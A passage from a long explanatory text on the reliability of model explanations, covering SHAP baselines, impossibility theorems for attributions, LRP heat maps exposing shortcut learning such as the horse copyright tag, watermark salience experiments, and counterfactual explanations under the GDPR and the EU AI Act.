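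The thousand X-rays from the hospital have this structure, with the lesion as x₁ and the sticker as x₂. Conditional draws give each feature 0.25 whether the model uses the lesion or the sticker, so they can't reveal the shortcut. Independent draws give 0.5 to the feature the model uses. But they require the model's outputs for X-rays with only one of the two features, and the hospital has no such X-rays.

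Janzing and colleagues defend independent draws on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, and changing one input leaves the others unchanged. An analyst can calculate the effect without knowing what causes what among real patients. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws and used independent ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake.

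Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for conditional draws, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts. Independent draws test a model on combinations that never occur, such as an X-ray with a sticker and no lesion, and can produce implausibly large attributions when features are highly correlated. Independent draws suit a designer who wants to find out which features the model uses, while conditional draws suit someone who wants to know which features predict its output in existing data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses cases where changing one feature of a real person changes another, as ageing may raise blood pressure. Its method separates direct from indirect effects, but the analyst must supply the causal relationships.

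Attributions also depend on the comparison group, or *baseline*. Suppose a model adds two features, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 for 90% of patients, and the second is 2 for half of them. For a patient with 2 on both, the attributions are 0.1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, even though the model weights them equally. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, since the rarer value does more to set the patient apart from the average. Moving the model to a hospital with different patients would change the attributions even though the model stayed the same.

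### Why a score needn't predict the effect of a change

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that changing it would do nothing. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such conclusions are unreliable for a large family of methods.

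Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which averages a model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

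Even in a model with one feature, the feature's Shapley value doesn't show how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, gives an applicant a 70% chance of a loan, and gives 50% on average. By completeness, the score for income is +0.2, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's chance, lower it or leave it unchanged. An applicant with exactly the average chance gets a score of zero, even if a small rise in income would change the decision. By linearity, the same holds for each feature of an additive model. For the readmission patient with 40 inpatient visits, SHAP applied to a model made only of curves would give the height of the visits curve at 40, but not show whether the curve is rising or falling there.

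Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models in general. For any score a feature could receive and any behaviour of the model as that feature varies near the input, some model has both, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes some values further away, for which one training example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

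It follows that nobody can rely on the score alone to decide whether raising a feature raises the output. Call the chance of recognising a model in which it does the *sensitivity*, and the chance of recognising one in which it doesn't the *specificity*, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

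This result concerns the worst case, and training might avoid the worst models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For the curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some but not all of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

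The image results are less damaging than they sound because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and changing one pixel usually has very little effect. In the husky experiment, LIME scored whole patches of the image. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates its scores, which divide up the difference between one output and the average output. The mistake is using those scores to predict how changing the input would affect the output.

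### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question: does an explanation of one output reveal anything about the model beyond the output itself? Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Seeing the output for one patient rules out some of these functions, and the functions that remain form the set F_predict. The explanation rules out more and leaves the set F_explain. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

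R(F_explain) < R(F_predict),

where R, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If R doesn't fall, the remaining functions fit arbitrary labels as well as they did before, and the explanation has barely narrowed down what the model does with other patients.

Whether an explanation passes depends on the class. The table includes *anchors*, which are rules such as "patients over 60 with a fever are classed as ill", together with the share of cases for which the rule holds.

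| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's slope at the input) | all differentiable functions | functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | decision trees of any depth |

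The result for gradients is intuitive because the slope at one point reveals little about a function that can bend sharply right beside it. SHAP's failure is more surprising because it uses outputs from a much wider range of inputs. It fails because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient, and a deep enough tree can produce almost any outputs for all other inputs. The result holds even for additive models if their curves can be jagged enough, because the height of a curve at 40 visits then implies nothing about its height at 41.

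Günther and colleagues argue that these explanations in their current form are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses, and doubt that they could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. People acting in bad faith can also build models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Simpler models and more queries

Defenders of these methods can find two replies in the same papers. The first is to restrict the class of models, since LIME and SHAP recover the weights of a linear model, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. The second is to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a guarantee are informative for any differentiable function whose slope is limited. This may not require a weak model, because researchers have built accurate image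 classifiers with very low curvature. But someone has to show that the model is smooth or shallow. "Informative" is also a weak standard, since any fall in complexity counts, and Günther and colleagues don't yet know how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

The second reply is to skip the scores and run an intervention test with enough queries. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many queries this takes if the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature. After n random queries within a distance δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

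1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

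A photograph has too many pixels for a researcher to test every combination, but LIME can suggest where to look with little computation. In the husky experiment, it highlighted the snow. A researcher could then have put snow behind a husky in one copy of a photograph and sand in another as a control, and compared the model's outputs. This would directly test the influence of snow in that photograph, without relying on LIME's kernel width or the theorems' assumptions about the class of models.

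## Horse photographs with a copyright tag, and heat maps of image classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose photographs that would make their husky classifier depend on snow. In the best-known case of a heat map exposing a shortcut, the shortcut arose by accident. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. The tag is distinctive of horse pictures, but it went unnoticed for almost a decade.

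Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on this collection. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in different areas of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear model. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for the network. But for a horse picture with a tag, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted the corner with the tag.

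The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier classified it correctly until they added the tag, and then it classed the picture as a horse. The correct result without the tag shows that the odd composition alone did not cause the error. Adding a patch of the same size without the text, like the control that DeGrave and colleagues used for X-ray markers, would also show whether any object in that corner has the same effect.

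Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### From the output back to the pixels

The simplest heat map of a network uses *gradients*. For an output f and a pixel value xᵢ, the score is

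|∂f / ∂xᵢ|,

the size of the change in the output per unit of change in that pixel. LIME needs many altered copies of a picture, but a program can compute every pixel's gradient in one pass backwards through the network.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input, which may not be what the user wants to know. Suppose the score for "horse" rises one for one with the strength of the tag until the score reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At a strength of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the tag blank even though the whole score comes from it. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a related problem in a network that plays the video game Breakout. The gradient map was strongest around the ball, where a ball would have changed the output most, and weaker on the ball itself.

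*Integrated gradients* avoids the blank tag by averaging the gradient on the way from a baseline x′, often an all-black picture, to the actual picture x:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

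*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, is the method behind the horse maps. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. If neuron i has the value xᵢ and passes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, then its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. The relevance in each layer adds up to the output.

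A very small network is enough to do this by hand. Let x₁ be the strength of the horse's shape and x₂ the strength of the tag, with two hidden neurons a and b:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁), score for "horse" = a + b.

For a picture with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, both neurons have the value 3 and the score is 6. Each neuron contributed 3 to the score, so each gets a relevance of 3. Neuron a received 1 from the horse and 2 from the tag, so 1 of its relevance goes to the horse and 2 to the tag. Neuron b received −1 from the horse and 4 from the tag.

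| | Horse's shape | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance from neuron a | 1 | 2 |
| Relevance from neuron b | −1 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 6 |
| Total if only positive contributions count | 1 | 5 |

The basic rule assigns the whole score to the tag. This fits the result of removing the horse, which lowers a to 2 and raises b to 4 but leaves the score at 6. The last row uses a common variant that follows only positive contributions, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their game-playing networks. It gives the horse a relevance of 1, although removing the horse doesn't change the score. Both rows add up to 6, so a correct sum doesn't show that a map is right. Relevance also need not equal the drop in score when something is removed. The basic rule gives the tag a relevance of 6, but removing the tag lowers the score only from 6 to 1, because neuron b switches off while neuron a still responds to the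 horse.

In this network the basic relevance of each input equals its gradient times its value (0 × 1 and 3 × 2). The same is true of any network built this way without added constants, so a pixel with the value 0 gets a relevance of 0, whatever its effect on the output. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline also gives such a pixel 0. To avoid this problem, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different rule in the lowest layer for video games with black backgrounds.

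### Sorting heat maps by the thousand

Someone had to look at the right horse picture to notice the tag, and nobody can study a heat map for every picture in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups the maps automatically:

1. A program computes an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to one small size and shape.
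3. It links maps that resemble each other and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to find groups. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates that the groups are well separated.
4. A person looks at a few maps from each group.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses. In one group, relevance lay on horses and riders, and in another, on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably forms two groups because the program compares only where the relevance lies, not what is pictured there.

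The procedure also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the engineers had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to use the strip as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the problem. When they filled the space differently, the network's output changed strongly.

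This extends the claim from single pictures to the whole collection, but only for strategies that depend on a particular part of the picture and not, for example, on its overall sharpness.

### The same fault in models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from pictures labelled by people. Many newer systems start from a *foundation model*, which engineers train on a very large collection without such labels and then reuse for many tasks. A shortcut in a foundation model can therefore pass into every system built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The journal version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

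A foundation model for images turns a picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x). Since it has no classes, the researchers explained why it treats two pictures as similar. They measured similarity as the sum of the products Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′), and computed

Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

The symbol ⊗ means that every patch of one picture is multiplied with every patch of the other, which gives a score for each pair of patches. PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, based the similarity between two X-rays of COVID-19 patients on written annotations that both images contained.

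A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. It made no errors on the NIH images, which were all negative. On a more varied collection, it wrongly classified 40% of the negative images as COVID-19, though the test set contained only 25 such images, so this was about ten mistakes.

Ordinary photographs provide more direct evidence. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures to their captions. Legible text in a picture helps with that task, and the heat maps for two garbage trucks showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner. The researchers trained a classifier on top of CLIP to tell eight kinds of truck apart. When they put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, whose maps had highlighted the truck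 itself, lost at most 0.3 points. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that respond most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

In photographs of fish, the heat maps highlighted people. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the kinds of fish, accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points for two of the foundation models. An ordinary network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, so part of the drop may have occurred because these pictures were harder to classify.

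Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a program that detects faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of good ones. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. Shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such detail, raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. Blurring the program's input recovered most of the lost performance. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every such detector it examined used flawed strategies in at least some cases.

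### Scrambled weights

The maps themselves may mislead, because a map can resemble the object in a picture for reasons that have little to do with the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This soon erased everything the network had learned, so a map that showed what it had learned should have changed too.

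Plain gradient maps changed when the network's upper layers were scrambled, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed. They still showed a neat outline of the object, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. A person judging by eye would probably have preferred them to the plain gradient maps.

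A method that fails this test can't be trusted to reveal a shortcut. Passing is weaker evidence, since a map can change when the weights do and still be wrong about the trained network. The test also relies on a scrambled network, which nobody would deploy, while users want to know whether they can use the maps to tell a trained network that uses a watermark from one that doesn't.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

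Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale translucent watermark over part of the image. In the *balanced* version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small image networks on five splits of the data, with five random starting points per split, and tested them on all three versions. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100.

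| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks used the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when it still indicated dogs and scored 13 points lower when it no longer did. The balanced networks did about equally well in every case. If heat maps reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in maps of the confounded networks than in maps of the balanced ones.

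Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values), and deconvolution, an older method that passes positive signals back through the layers. Ignoring plus and minus signs, they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average importance. The middle columns below give this ratio for cat pictures with the watermark. The last two columns cover cats and dogs together. One gives the share of the variation in the ratio explained by whether the picture has a watermark, across all three kinds of training. The other gives the share explained by whether training was confounded or balanced.

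| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Due to presence of watermark | Due to confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

Every method highlighted the watermark in every condition. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, gave it a ratio of 1.79 on the same cat pictures. A good method would also respond when a feature that matters appears in the picture, so the high percentages for the watermark's presence aren't damaging by themselves. The 2% and 3% are damaging, because the difference between confounded and balanced training, though real and in the right direction, is tiny compared with the differences between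 pictures. An engineer normally has only one network, with no balanced version to compare it with, and couldn't tell from a ratio of 1.9 whether its training was confounded or balanced.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect *salience*, meaning how bright or sharply outlined something is. To test whether brightness or outlines mattered, they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and light pixels low ones. The pictures stayed the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the pale watermark now got less importance than the same area without it, under all three kinds of training. This is expected from the rule of multiplying by the pixel's value. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, so they seem to respond more to edges.

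A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. All the methods except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

### Features that cancel noise

There is also a deeper reason why a balanced watermark might get a high score. Suppose a network estimates the severity of a disease, called the signal, from two measurements:

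x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise.

For example, x₁ could be the brightness of the lung on an X-ray, which depends on the disease and on the exposure, and x₂ the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure. If exposure is unrelated to disease, x₂ alone says nothing about the patient. But the best possible model is

x₁ − x₂ = signal,

which is right every time. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor*, because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature.

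For a patient with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the output is 2, and both LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give scores of 5 and −3. These scores are faithful, since changing x₂ changes the output. A reader who mistakes the corner for a shortcut and deletes it would make the model worse. If signal and noise vary equally, the best prediction of the signal from x₁ alone is x₁/2 (measuring both from their averages), with a mean squared error of half the signal's variance.

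A translucent watermark can have the same role. A network might use the watermark's pixels to work out what the animal beneath it looks like. However, Clark and colleagues doubt that this explains most of their results. If it did, networks trained with balanced watermarks should have highlighted them more than networks trained without watermarks, but they highlighted them less.

An engineer who wants to tell a suppressor from a shortcut needs to run an intervention test and then check in the data whether the feature predicts the answer by itself. A shortcut passes both tests, while a suppressor passes only the first. The horse tag passes both, so the finding that it is a shortcut holds even if the heat map would have highlighted the tag anyway.

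### In defence of the maps

Some of Clark and colleagues' results are less damaging to heat maps than they first appear. The watermark got its highest scores in networks that had never seen one in training, but it did affect their output. Their AUC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced pictures and to 84.7 when most of the dogs had a watermark, which suggests that the watermark pushed the output towards "cat". A heat map that highlights the watermark is therefore right about its influence, even though the networks never learned to use it. The researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so their ratio can't separate a push towards "cat" from one towards "dog". The heat maps are harder to defend for the balanced networks, whose AUC barely depended on the watermark, though individual outputs may still have changed.

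The horse study gives the maps some support. Both classifiers received the same tagged picture, but only one map highlighted the tag. If the maps depended only on salience, both should have highlighted it. However, the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which could also explain the difference. Clark and colleagues tested only one common type of network, with the methods' default settings.

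Two authors of the horse study, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, have since worked on explanations in terms of larger patterns. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, first rewrite a picture as a sum of patterns from a fixed list, such as edges at various angles, plus a remainder so that nothing is lost. They then score the patterns instead of the pixels. One way to score pattern dⱼ, present with strength αⱼ, is

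f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ),

the change in the output when the pattern is taken out. This is an intervention test, so a bright pattern that the model ignores gets a score of zero. Another version divides up the LRP scores of the pixels among the patterns, and there Clark and colleagues' objection still applies, because any undue weight on bright pixels passes into the patterns.

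## A refused phone contract and counterfactual explanations

Engineers use heat maps and attributions to find faults in a model. People turned down by a model usually want to know why, whether the decision was correct, and what would change it. In a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month, European judges considered what such people may demand.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that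 it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in 2019. The company still told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out the minimum the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

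- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought she couldn't tell whether the company's account was true without such material. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

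### What the court decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that this is a right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The main purpose is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

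A complex formula alone doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't refuse to explain its system just because the system is complicated. For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

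A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but the person who receives a short, readable explanation usually can't check whether it is. The formula and other people's scores would help her, but these are the items that a company is most likely to call secret or that contain other people's data. In practice, the check may depend on whether an authority or a judge has someone who can run the calculation.

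### Searching for the smallest change

The court's suggestion closely resembles a *counterfactual explanation*, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed for automated decisions. Such an explanation states that the output would have been different if certain inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, a view the 2025 judgment contradicts. They recommended counterfactuals partly because a company can provide them without revealing how its model works.

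To find one, a program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, x′ an altered one, f the model and y′ the output the applicant wanted. The search changes the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed, unlike training. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real application. The program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

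Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, meaning the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much.

Suppose a lender scores applicants as

3 × income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at the current address

and accepts anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with an income of 28 and 4 years at her address scores 84 + 8 = 92. She needs 8 more points, so she would pass with an income of about 30.7 (8/3 ≈ 2.7 more) or with 8 years at the address (8/2 = 4 more).

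If the median absolute deviation is 6 for income and 3 for years, the rise in income has a distance of 2.67/6 = 0.44 and the longer residence has a distance of 4/3 = 1.33. The program will report the rise in income because its distance is smaller. With λ = 0.01, it stops at a score of 97.2, because closing the rest of the gap would increase the distance by more than it would reduce the penalty. With λ = 1, it reaches 99.97, and rounding the income up gives a pass.

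Suppose instead that the other people in the data have similar incomes but very different lengths of residence, with deviations of 2 for income and 8 for years. The distances become 1.33 and 0.5, so the program reports the change in years, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. If the analyst uses ordinary squared distance without weights, the explanation changes both, giving an income of 29.85 and 5.23 years of residence.

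The method works less well for photographs. The nearest image that changes a network's output often differs from the original only by changes too faint to see, called *adversarial perturbations*. If a classifier labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf, the search would probably return an almost identical picture rather than one without snow.

### Several true answers

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have passed with any of these combinations:

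| Income (thousands of euros) | Years at the address | Score | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.7 | 4 | 100.1 | a pay rise |
| 28 | 8 | 100 | a four-year wait |
| 30 | 5 | 100 | a smaller pay rise and a one-year wait |
| 26 | 11 | 100 | a seven-year wait, even with a pay cut |

No single counterfactual is *the* reason for the refusal. A company that wanted to discourage questions could choose one that the applicant can't act on. She might be able to earn more by next year, but she can't have lived at her address for eight years by then. Researchers call a counterfactual *actionable* if the person could bring it about. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, so that a feature they can't change doesn't hide others that they could.

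Even an actionable counterfactual can be bad advice, because it assumes everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 32 in another city. The income alone would raise her score to 104, but moving resets her years at the address to zero, so she scores 96 and the lender refuses her again. To be accepted after moving, she would need an income of about 33.3. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave such causal links out of their method. They argue that an accurate causal model of people's circumstances is hard to build and even harder to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without one.

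An applicant can also raise her score without becoming more likely to pay. Length of residence might predict repayment because people with steady finances move less often. If she spends four more years in a flat she can barely afford, she gains eight points but may have become a worse risk. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only what the decision-maker believes, and they give the example of someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If that person lent money, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in early January" could be a faithful explanation of the decision, but it wouldn't be evidence that Capricorns repay their debts.

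### EU law after the 2026 amendments

The right that CK relied on already applies. It covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's AI Act adds a second right in *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. This right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a European leasing association, points out that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud.

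If a person considers that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system to give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, if an employee makes them based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which suggests that someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

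Before the amendments, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable from the compliance company Holistic AI, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to the Annex III list only from 2 December 2027.

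A question-and-answer document from the Council of the European Union on the draft amendments says that no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. On this reading, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but nobody can use it against a credit-scoring system until 2 December 2027. Neither article states this consequence explicitly, so a court could disagree.

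Günther and colleagues doubted that attributions could satisfy Article 86. The 2025 judgment suggests a lower standard than theirs, at least under the GDPR, because a true statement about the applicant's own case may be enough.

### One applicant and the whole model

A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a decision. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have passed with an income of 30.7 instead of 28, she can compare the 28 with her payslips. If she earns 31, the lender has the wrong data and she can demand a correction. Anyone with access to the model can also check the explanation by rerunning the application with the higher income. A Shapley value for income would not show her how much more she needed to earn.

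However, she learns very little about how the model treats anyone else. Suppose the lender also refuses everybody over 60, whatever their score. An applicant aged 35 would receive the same explanations about income and residence, and they would still be true. If she knew that the score was a weighted sum, she could work out from two counterfactuals that €1,000 of income counts as much as a year and a half at the same address, but she can't learn from the counterfactuals that it is a weighted sum.

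Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then used a program to find changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the three white students, the program changed only the exam score. For the two Black students, it changed the exam score and changed their race to white. The network used race, but a white student who read only her own explanation would have seen no sign of that. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

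In *Explainable AI Policy*, published by a Canadian think tank, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that policy should distinguish built-in from post-hoc explanations, especially for high-risk uses. They criticise regulators for demanding explainability without specifying which kind. In their view, an explanation must be both understandable and accurate about the whole process, but many post-hoc methods build a second model that only estimates what the first one does. The lender's rule about age supports their argument, because it would be easy to see in a model built as a table of points. All three are executives of PolyML, a machine-learning company, and their paper also presents a new technique for building explainable models, so they may have a commercial interest in the distinction.

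One objection is that an applicant may gain little from a description of the model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues warn that if companies had to convey this logic to laypeople, they might be unable to use many standard methods, including networks with more than ten million parameters. Rudin would answer that readable models usually do about as well on credit records. A stronger objection is that the distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanations doesn't separate reliable explanations from unreliable ones. A counterfactual is post-hoc, but it gives the model's own output for a changed input and involves no second model. "Equal weighting" sounds like a description of a simple, readable model, yet it didn't account for CK's refusal.

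The distinction is more useful in rules about what a lender must show a regulator than in those about what it must tell an applicant. CK needed to know what had counted against her, and could have learned it from a few accurate counterfactuals. An authority investigating whether a lender discriminates needs access to the model or, as Wachter and colleagues themselves suggest, a statistical analysis of many of its decisions.

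## Planted faults in image models, and whether explanations warn the user

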